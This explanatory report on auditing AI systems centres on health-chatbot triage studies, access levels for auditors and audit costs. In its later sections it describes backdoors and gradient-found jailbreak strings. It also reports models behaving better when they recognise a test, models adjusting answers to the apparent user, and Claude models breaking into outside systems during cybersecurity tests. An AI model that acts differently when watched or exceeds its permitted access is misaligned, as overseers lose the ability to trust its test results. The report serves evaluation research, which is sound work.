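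The second experiment used a real language-model system that extracts facts such as housing problems and drug use from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked its output on 81 notes in 28 categories. The system agreed with the annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across categories and fell below the required 83% in 11 of them. The adaptive auditor started with no information about which categories were weak, but it learned to concentrate on them. Only an auditor given the weak categories in advance detected the problem more often than the adaptive version that adjusted its bets and spread its stake.

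Both experiments used data whose right answers were known or simulated, and neither involved human auditors. They are good evidence that the statistics work, but they don't show how quickly a cardiologist would find a chatbot's weaknesses.

Weak auditors often passed faulty systems. In the science experiment, auditors with a fixed plan frequently rejected the auditor's null even though the system was bad at chemistry. The rejections were mathematically correct because these auditors weren't going to find the weakness. But a customer who read only that the system had passed could easily conclude it was reliable. The 5% error rate only protects a sound system from a false accusation, so it doesn't help a customer whose auditor looks in the wrong places.

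An assessor can measure this weakness by trying the search on a system known to have the fault. Kaur describes a search that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If it instead succeeded against 85% of safe systems, finding nothing would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Developers often have suitable faulty models, but almost none publish how well their searches do against them. The doctor could make a rough version of such a model by instructing a general-purpose chatbot to treat nausea as a stomach bug, then asking a colleague who doesn't know about the instruction to find out what is wrong with it.

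## A worked example: testing a health chatbot on emergencies

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for questions about symptoms and test results. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital and medical school in New York, began testing whether it would clearly tell someone in a real emergency to go to the emergency room (Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that it often didn't. OpenAI objected to the method, and a team in Australia examined how much the method had affected the result.

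### How the test worked

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, ranging from a sore throat to a suspected blood clot in the leg. Each had two versions. One gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as heart rate and blood results. This made 60 vignettes. For each one, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
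- B: book a doctor's appointment for some time in the coming weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours
- D: get to an emergency room now

Three physicians on the team independently used published guidelines to choose the right letter, and they agreed closely (kappa = 0.90). For half of the vignettes, they accepted two neighbouring letters, such as C or D for the suspected clot.

The team then varied four facts: whether the patient was Black or white, whether they were a man or a woman, whether they mentioned someone else's opinion of the symptoms, and whether they faced an obstacle such as poor insurance. This gave 16 versions of each vignette and 960 answers in all. Between 9 and 11 January, the researchers entered each version in a new conversation on the ordinary website, so they tested the product that people use.

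Every prompt contained the same instructions. ChatGPT Health had to rely only on the message, explain its advice in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state how confident it was. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked the patient a question.

### What the researchers found

Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means advising more. Among vignettes with a single accepted letter, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (52%), each time recommending seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged patients who could safely stay at home in 83 of 128 answers (65%), though it never sent them to the emergency room. It did better on the two middle levels of urgency, choosing correctly in 93% of B cases and 77% of C cases.

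The chatbot's explanations of the asthma case were odd. In one, it mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of not breathing well enough, but played this down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13% of answers when the patient passed on another person's remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, compared with 3% without a remark. Some of the remarks were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, although the paper's abstract describes this as the effect of friends or family playing down symptoms. In clear-cut urgent cases and emergencies, the remarks made no significant difference. Race and sex also made no significant difference, but the test was too small to rule out an effect that would matter to patients.

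ChatGPT Health can also show a banner with a suicide helpline. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt gave only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when the prompt also included normal test results. The researchers wrote five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared at least once in only four of 14 vignettes.

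Mount Sinai's announcement goes further, quoting a senior author who said the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence for this is thin. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement reports that the banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers to patients who were actively suicidal and had thought of a method, and in 23 of 96 answers to those who hadn't thought of one. Each of those totals comes entirely from one scenario. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), the team told a reviewer that it had found no systematic relationship between the banner and the severity of the case. The banner's erratic appearance is a problem in itself, but the data don't show that it favoured lower-risk patients.

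### OpenAI's response and the reviewers' doubts

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that it had designed ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that asking for a single verdict on a single prompt didn't test this. It also said that only a limited number of people had access so far. This seems inconsistent with the 40 million daily users in Mount Sinai's announcement, but that figure probably includes everyone who asks ChatGPT about health.

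The journal's reviewers had raised similar doubts before publication. One thought the prompts were unlike anything a real patient would write, and suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer freely and sorting the answers into categories afterwards. The researchers replied that fixed letters made the scoring reproducible and left less to interpretation. They hadn't tried any other wording, and they acknowledged in the paper that free answers might have been more hedged. The reviewer also asked whether the chatbot's stated confidence was lower when it was wrong. It was only slightly lower, averaging 76% for wrong answers and 79% for correct ones.

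The same reviewer worried that the main claim depended on only four emergency vignettes. These four describe just two patients, each with and without test findings. One has asthma and is still wheezing after using an inhaler four times. The other has type 1 diabetes and early ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health's results were very uneven:

| Emergency vignette | Under-triaged answers |
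|---|---|
| Asthma, with test findings | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms and history only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test findings | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms and history only | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. In response to the reviewer, the team tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 128 answers. Including these answers lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because the illnesses were not a random sample from real use.

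The reviewer's last objection was that most of the 16 variations hardly affected the answers, so the team hadn't really run 960 separate tests. This is the design effect again, and it means the 52% is based on far less evidence than 64 independent answers would provide.

### Does the answer format cause the failures?

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the failure came from the exam-like format. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, so they tested other models through developer interfaces. Their results can show that the format matters, but not how much it mattered for ChatGPT Health.

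AI models first wrote 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction. Five models then answered the scenarios both with the exam-like instructions and when they were presented as ordinary messages from a patient. Their average accuracy was 63.6% with the instructions and 70.1% without.

One asthma case produced a much larger difference. The researchers changed only whether the model had to choose a letter or could answer in its own words. When they had to choose a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs, GPT-5.2 in four (16%) and Gemini 3 Flash in six (24%). All three recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

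An early version of the paper stopped there, and its title blamed the format and not the models' ability. The team then repeated the test with Ramaswamy and colleagues' own 60 vignettes, using the plainest of the 16 versions and six models. An AI model rewrote each vignette in a patient's voice without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight of them. Two AI graders converted the free-text answers into letters. This time free text didn't help:

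| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accurate, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues now accept that their first conclusion, that natural conversation fixes the models' failures, doesn't hold in general. But the same models can appear to fail on the same four emergencies from 17% to 50% of the time, depending on how the assessor words the case and collects the answer.

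Much of this probably comes from a gap in the scale. In free text, the models usually told the asthma patient with no test results to go to an urgent care clinic or an emergency department today. The scale has "within 24–48 hours" (C) and "now" (D), but nothing for "today". The graders scored such answers as C, which counts as a failure. A model that has to pick a letter must choose an option that is either more or less urgent than its own advice. On the new asthma case, three models mostly chose the less urgent one. On the original ketoacidosis case without test results, all six chose D every time, although their free-text advice often scored as C.

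About 60% of the free-text answers also made urgent care depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. A doctor on the phone would wait for the reading and then decide, but the test ended after one message. Because each format produced a separate answer, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the difference between formats came from changes in the models' advice and how much came from the scoring alone.

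Other studies confirm that an assessor can't predict the effect of the format. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise*, gave the patient's-voice cases to three small models whose internal workings they could inspect. Free text raised one model's accuracy by 17 percentage points and lowered the accuracy of a larger model from the same family by 10. In both formats, the models contained information about urgency while they processed the patient's story. The difference in accuracy seemed to arise when they chose an answer.

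*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the answer format made little difference. The chatbots recognised 94% of psychiatric emergencies when they had to choose a letter and 96% when they wrote a one-sentence recommendation. In nearly all their mistakes, they rated a case as more urgent than it was. However, each message contained every relevant fact, so the chatbots had little reason to ask the patient anything.

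### Which findings survive

Ramaswamy and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the critique, although their answers to the reviewers address some of the same points.

The 52% figure isn't reliable as a general failure rate, but the evidence for the asthma failure is stronger than the critique suggests, at least for the vignette with test findings. The six other models received that case with the original wording and had to answer with a letter, and they chose the emergency room in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health didn't choose it in 13 of 16 answers, including its one answer to the version the other models saw. The format of that version was the same for every model, so it can't be the whole explanation. The researchers' log lists ChatGPT Health's underlying model as a version of GPT-5 mini, and a smaller model may have been worse at this task.

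It's harder to say who was right about the asthma case that included no test findings. The other models also mostly chose less than emergency care, whatever the format. Ramaswamy's three physicians had chosen D as the reference answer for both asthma vignettes, citing guidelines. The physician who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't accept it for either. That audit doesn't settle the matter, because it was done by one doctor who also co-wrote the critique, but it does mean that 28 of the 33 failures depend on a disputed reference answer.

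Fraile Navarro and colleagues also point out that ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four emergency vignettes in their plainest versions. This result overstates how well ChatGPT Health did, because the plainest version of the asthma case without test findings was the only one of that case's 16 versions it got right.

The 65% over-triage rate has a similar weakness to the 52%, since it comes from only four scenarios. In one, a young adult had bright red rectal bleeding, and nearly every answer recommended seeing a doctor, as many doctors might. Missing information seems to explain much of the rest. ChatGPT Health over-triaged non-urgent patients in 95% of answers when it had only symptoms and history, but in 34% when it also had test findings. Asking for more information might have helped, but the prompt didn't allow it.

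The critique gives some support to the finding about other people's remarks. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 versions of the ketoacidosis case without test results. It recommended emergency care in all eight versions that had no remark, but in only one of the eight that included one. GPT-5.2 recommended it every time. So a friend's opinion can sway some models even in a clear emergency, an effect Ramaswamy and colleagues hadn't found in ChatGPT Health.

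No one has challenged the finding that the suicide banner appeared erratically. The banner is part of the product, so a test of other models through a developer interface couldn't have checked it.

These findings are for ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and Mount Sinai says the team plans to test updated versions. Newer general-purpose chatbots still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The questions differed from those put to ChatGPT Health, so the figures can't show how much the technology has improved since January.

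### What changes when patients do the typing

Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better with patients' incomplete messages than with tidy vignettes. OpenAI's reply implied that it would do better in a real conversation, where it could ask for missing details. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI had tested this with patients.

In a 2024 randomised trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or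 a trusted health website.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and was better at naming a relevant condition.

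In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of cases, well below their score when given the full scenario. People had often left out important details. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the opening message was incomplete in 16 of them. Only seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later.

The chatbot's answers, and how people used them, caused further problems. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation. Only a third of these were right, and the conditions users chose were hardly more accurate. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of the symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

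An expert who tests the model alone will miss both kinds of loss, because they know which symptoms to mention and which part of the answer matters. A failure in such a test is still worth reporting, because it occurs even when the chatbot has the facts, but a pass is much weaker evidence of what a patient would do.

Simulated patients aren't a good substitute for real people. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it chose the right level of care in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, doing better than real people on both. Its results were also a poor predictor of which scenarios people would find hard.

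The trial is limited too, because its participants weren't ill and its three models are now very old. Newer chatbots may be better at asking questions and giving clear advice. But the trial had a comparison group. Because the ChatGPT Health study lacked one, we don't know how many people with that asthma attack would have gone to hospital after a web search.

### A better protocol

A repeat of the ChatGPT Health test should keep several features of the original. The researchers tested the real product, started a new conversation each time and based their reference answers on guidelines. They also wrote each scenario with and without test findings, which showed how strongly the advice depended on those findings. They published their prompts and answers, so another team could rerun the vignettes and find out what made up the 52%.

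The biggest improvement would be to cover more emergencies. The team could have used its 64 answers to test 64 different emergencies once each, instead of four vignettes 16 times each. A smaller separate set could still test what happens when a friend says it's nothing. The scale also needs an option for "today", and clinicians who didn't write the paper should set the reference answers.

The assessor could let the chatbot answer freely, then ask it in the same conversation to choose a letter. Clinicians would grade the free answer without seeing the letter. Both scores would then apply to the same advice, so a difference between them would come from the scoring.

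Fraile Navarro and colleagues also recommend letting the chatbot ask questions, with the patient's answers scripted in advance. To test whether the chatbot asks the important question about pain, the script might have the woman in the doctor's story mention her jaw only if it does.

Finally, the assessor should have members of the public work through some of the scenarios with the chatbot, while a comparison group uses whatever it normally would. This part can be much smaller than the expert test if it concentrates on a few dangerous cases. The assessor should score whether people decide to get emergency care, because they may misread or ignore a correct answer.

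## What testing from outside cannot show

Even if the doctor follows that protocol and the chatbot passes, the doctor won't know how it handles messages nobody thought to try, or why it gave the answers it did. The company may also replace the model next week. Better access would close only some of these gaps.

### The argument against relying on black-box tests

In the 2024 paper that supplied the definitions of access used so far, Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. They review other people's research and report no experiments of their own.

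Assessors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible 50-word messages. Assessors have to guess which of these matter, and their guesses tend to miss certain kinds of failure. One example is a backdoor, a bad behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, such as an odd phrase that somebody planted in the training data. Attackers can also use software to find strings of text that break a chatbot's safeguards. Some of these strings look like gibberish, so an expert would be very unlikely to type one.

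Expert testers can miss inputs that only an attacker would type. This matters less for claims about everyday use, because a frightened patient wouldn't type them either. For those claims, a doctor testing the system can sample real messages, and 200 tests without a failure put an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate. Casper and colleagues are right that a finite number of questions can't guarantee anything about a black box "without additional assumptions". It's often reasonable to assume that next month's patients will write much like last month's, but it isn't safe to assume the same about attackers.

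An outsider also can't test the parts of a product separately. ChatGPT Health's suicide banner, for example, appeared erratically. The language model may control when the banner appears, or a separate filter that scans the conversation may do so. An outside tester couldn't tell a fault in the model from a fault in the filter, though the two would need different repairs.

The results also depend on which questions the assessor asks and how. In the previous section's example, the same models seemed to miss anywhere from 17% to 50% of four emergencies. A developer who knows the questions can make this problem worse by correcting only those answers and not the underlying fault.

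Finally, explanations drawn from a system's outputs are unreliable. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models' stated reasons tended not to match how they had reached their answers, so ChatGPT Health's comments on the asthma case may not show a doctor why it got that case wrong.

Changing one fact at a time gives better evidence, but the cause may still be unclear. Deleting the nausea from the woman's story also makes the message shorter and perhaps calmer, and the chatbot might be responding to that instead.

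### What each kind of access allows

Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each kind of access makes possible. In slightly simplified form, their table looks like this:

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of test questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks written by hand, copied from another model or found by trial and error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
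| Attacks guided by the model's word probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by gradients | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks on the model's internal values | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Study of the model's inner workings | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Further training of the model | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Review of the developer's methods, data and source code | No | No | No | No | Yes |
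| Tests designed to fill gaps in the developer's own | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A gradient measures how the output would change if the input changed slightly. Software can follow gradients towards an input that makes the model fail, which is usually much faster than guessing. With de facto white-box access, the assessor can run any such process on the developer's servers but can't take the weights away.

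An outsider can get some of these benefits from open models. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading closed models of 2023, by using gradients to develop attacks on open models and then trying them on the closed ones.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a failure is absent, which is hard to get by asking questions. Casper and colleagues imagine a chatbot that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. An outside tester can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. Someone who can read the model's activations can train a small program to predict the user's politics from them. If the program fails, the model probably holds no information about the user's politics and so can't adapt its answers to them.

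If the program succeeds, the assessor learns much less than if it fails. A model may hold information about a patient's sex without using it, and in medicine the model sometimes should use that information.

Testing from outside cannot show whether a model missed the danger or detected it and then chose the wrong letter. The three small models in the previous section, for example, held information about urgency but seemed to go wrong when choosing an answer. A doctor with an ordinary account couldn't check which of these happens in ChatGPT Health.

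A medical expert may find the developer's documents more useful than the model's weights. If the developer had tested the chatbot thoroughly on chest pain but never on jaw pain, the doctor could see from its records that jaw pain needed testing. Examining the training data can also uncover problems that no question to the chatbot would reveal. Researchers who audited widely used datasets found child sexual abuse material that earlier checks had overlooked.

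Developers worry that deeper access will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting assessors build their tests on a mock model and having the developer run them on the real one. They also suggest having assessors work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Assessors need to keep their test cases private too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that any workable arrangement has to protect both sides.

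### What later work confirmed and changed

Later papers mostly agree with Casper and colleagues, partly because some of the same people wrote them. Stephen Casper also co-wrote *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) with Charnock, Tlaie and others. According to that paper, outside evaluators still often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice asks companies to provide "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

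White-box methods haven't yet delivered the thorough understanding that Casper and colleagues hoped for. They acknowledged in 2024 that nobody knew how to scale such analysis to large models, and today's tools still have the limits described earlier.

The debate has also moved beyond the model itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model isn't enough:

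- A company may use a model internally long before release, and some of the worst harm could happen then.
- The risk depends on the company's procedures as well as the model, including whether its monitoring covers every use.
- The model may be able to tell that it's being tested.

White-box access to the finished model would do little about the first two problems. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for companies, wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo is trying to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the first two points are hard to dispute.

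In September 2026, the leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A later section describes the terms.

### Systems that respond to the test or the tester

A system can behave well on tests and badly elsewhere. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model could behave more safely when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that one recent model took shortcuts less often when told it was being tested, but calls the result very tentative.

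A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can include the user's account email address in the text the model receives. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, who work with Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, tested whether including the address affects the model's answers (*User awareness in frontier models*).

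Researchers gave Claude 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. In tasks unrelated to the user's identity, Claude had to predict its own behaviour in dilemmas, estimate its chances of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to borderline harmful requests.

The average effects were small. When the user was a well-known person in AI rather than an ordinary user, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. It was 1.5 points less confident about solving hard problems, and its grades out of 10 were 0.11 points lower. It refused outright about as often.

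A few people had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, and its answers to borderline requests were suspicious 7.3 points less often. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, its answers to those requests were suspicious 14 points more often.

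The researchers then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. 22 models reported less confidence in their own behaviour to Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. They had picked Askell because the effect was so large in the first experiment, so these results don't show how models treat a typical expert. In a full repeat on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, Askell ranked only 45th for overall effect.

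Reading the model's written reasoning would have revealed little of this. In the main experiment, fewer than 1% of the reasoning records included any mention of recognising the user. Such mentions were common with some older models but almost absent with the newest Claude and GPT models, whose answers still changed.

None of the tasks was medical, and none of the groups consisted of doctors, so it's unclear whether using a cardiologist's account would affect a health chatbot's advice. Still, if the chatbot remembers from earlier conversations that the user is a cardiologist, it may reasonably answer as it would answer a colleague, and the result won't apply to patients. The doctor can use a fresh account with memory turned off, then repeat some of the cases from the account of someone with no medical background.

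### Services that change after the test

Even a perfect result describes only the system tested. LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI within days of the Stanford team's last test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies adjust the model and the software around it, and users change their habits. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

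An outsider often can't tell when that happens, since a company can change a product without announcing it. The doctor could keep 20 private cases and rerun them every week. A sudden shift in the answers would suggest that the product had changed and that the full test needed repeating. But 20 cases would miss many changes, including any that affected only rare messages.

### What inside information adds

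Some failures never appear in a product that outsiders can test. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found the incidents. An AI agent searched about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered these records in August while gathering material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

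Access to the records was essential, but it didn't guarantee a complete search. The prospect of showing the records to outsiders also led Anthropic to find something its own search had missed.

Other companies reported similar incidents. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies with disclosing them but points out that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. That claim may be slightly too strong as a general rule, because AI agents sometimes leave traces in public. Transluce's *Research* page lists several cases of suspicious activity that investigators found through a public website-scanning service. In some cases, though, they couldn't identify the model or who was running it.

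METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is a clearer test of what inside information adds, because a public version of the same report exists for comparison. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, roughly a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, was low as of July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument using the internal version.

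Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of that version would conclude.

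The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. They learned about the weakness in the monitoring from a document, not by questioning a model or looking at its weights. They also had to rely on Anthropic's account of the facts. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. After its feedback, the reviewers improved their methodology and otherwise made only minor wording changes and clarifications.

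METR had much wider access for two assessments on AI's role in AI research, published in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used the private report and extensive other internal data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

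Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could not check most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even an unredacted report might not have settled the matter.

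### Four levels of assurance

Readers need a way to judge what conclusions an audit can support. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies with the most capable models. At higher levels, auditors have to take less on trust, and the work generally costs more.

| Level | Feasible in January 2026? | What a favourable conclusion would mean |
|---|---|---|
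| AAL-1 | Yes, as the best current practice | A particular system has the stated properties, provided that the company's information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading companies | The company's wider practices also hold up, and the auditors relied less on its statements |
| AAL-3 | No | The conclusion covers the company's systems and practices, with still fewer untested assumptions |
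| AAL-4 | No | The auditors can also rule out that the company deceived them about anything important |

Suppose the health chatbot's developer tells auditors that it sends every failed emergency case to a medical team. At AAL-1, the auditors might test the chatbot and largely accept this statement. At AAL-2, they might interview the medical team and look at records of how it handled the cases. At AAL-4, they would also need to rule out that the company had shown them a misleading selection of records, which is much harder.

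Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI generally. The doctor's test probably wouldn't reach it, because the paper defines these audits as using non-public information. METR's October review looks closer to the bottom of the scale than the top, because it relied on Anthropic's own report. The access companies promised in September could make AAL-2 realistic at some of them.

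The scheme is useful because it makes auditors state what they took on trust. But the levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the system is, so a dangerous product could still receive a very thorough audit. Many of the paper's authors also work for organisations that carry out or promote audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit from greater demand for them.

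### Why black-box tests are still useful

Black-box tests examine the product that people use, while an assessor with deeper access may be testing a different version of it. In the cybersecurity incidents, for example, Claude was running without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models. This is standard in such tests, but it means the results don't describe what an ordinary customer would get.

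Tests from outside also need no special permission from the developer, as long as the assessor keeps to the terms of use. The doctor can publish every question and answer without giving the company a chance to remove any. Other people can then repeat the test to check the result, which nobody outside can do with the evidence redacted from METR's assessment.

A black-box test can also prove that a failure exists. If the chatbot repeatedly tells the woman with the aching jaw to rest, that advice is unsafe whatever an inspection of its weights finds. White-box access might explain the error, and internal records might show that the developer already knew about it, but testers need neither to prove that the error exists.

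In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than looking at its source code, such as input/output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is plausible for a narrow question such as how often a chatbot misses heart attacks, which would be hard to answer from source code alone. It is much less plausible for questions about how a company trains or monitors its models.

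Deep access doesn't make up for a poor method either. An assessor with the weights, the training data and on-site access could still test the system on only two emergency patients, or use a faulty answer key. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful now that companies have promised evaluators access. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

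## What an assessment costs and who pays

The doctor's biggest expense will be other experts' time. Asking a chatbot a question costs about a cent, but someone has to write the cases, agree on the right answers and read the chatbot's responses.

### A budget for the doctor's test

Suppose the doctor uses 60 cases in 16 versions each, the same numbers as in the ChatGPT Health study, and lets the chatbot answer in its own words. The experts and the statistician charge $150 an hour, a round number chosen for the example. The cost of their time would rise or fall in proportion to that rate.

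| Item | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 60 cases | 1 hour each | $9,000 |
| Checking 60 cases | 3 experts, 15 minutes each per case | $6,750 |
| Typing in 960 prompts | 2 minutes each, by an assistant at $30 an hour | $960 |
| Grading 960 answers | 2 graders, 3 minutes each per answer | $14,400 |
| Statistics | 20 hours | $3,000 |
| Legal advice | 5 hours at $400 an hour | $2,000 |
| **Total** | | **$36,110** |

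If the first two graders failed to settle 15% of the answers, as happened among the German physicians, a third grader would add about $1,080.

A script can enter the prompts if the product has a developer interface. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) lists the May 2026 prices for Claude Opus 4.7 as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, 960 prompts of 300 tokens with answers of 400 tokens would cost about $11.

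Grading takes up 40% of the budget, and the easiest way to reduce it is to use fewer versions of each case. If the correlation between versions is 0.5, using four instead of 16 would save $10,800 in grading and reduce the effective sample size only from about 113 to 96. The doctor could use the savings to write, check and grade about 33 more cases in four versions each, which would raise the effective sample size to about 149. All 16 versions are worth paying for only if the doctor wants to know how the variations affect the advice.

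Making the chatbot choose a letter removes the $14,400, because software can compare the letter with the reference answer. A team with $22,000 could afford this test with letters but not with free text. Since the answer format can change the measured failure rate, a doctor with a small budget may end up measuring something slightly different from what patients would experience.

An AI grader is a possible compromise. Two physicians could check 200 of its grades for $3,000, though 200 may be too few.

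Retesting costs more than people tend to expect. If the developer says it has fixed the chatbot, the doctor will want some cases the developer hasn't seen for the retest. Replacing 20 of the 60 cases and grading 960 new answers would cost about $20,600. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, mentions a new certification scheme for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. On that schedule, the doctor's retests would cost over $80,000 a year, more than twice the cost of the original test.

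### What real assessments have cost

An outsider can sometimes buy access cheaply. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two hiring tools that predict job applicants' personalities. The researchers paid $2,250 for nine months' membership of one and $753.82 for the other, not counting their own time over almost ten months of experiments. Academic studies often look cheap because their costs leave out the time of experts whom a university or hospital already pays.

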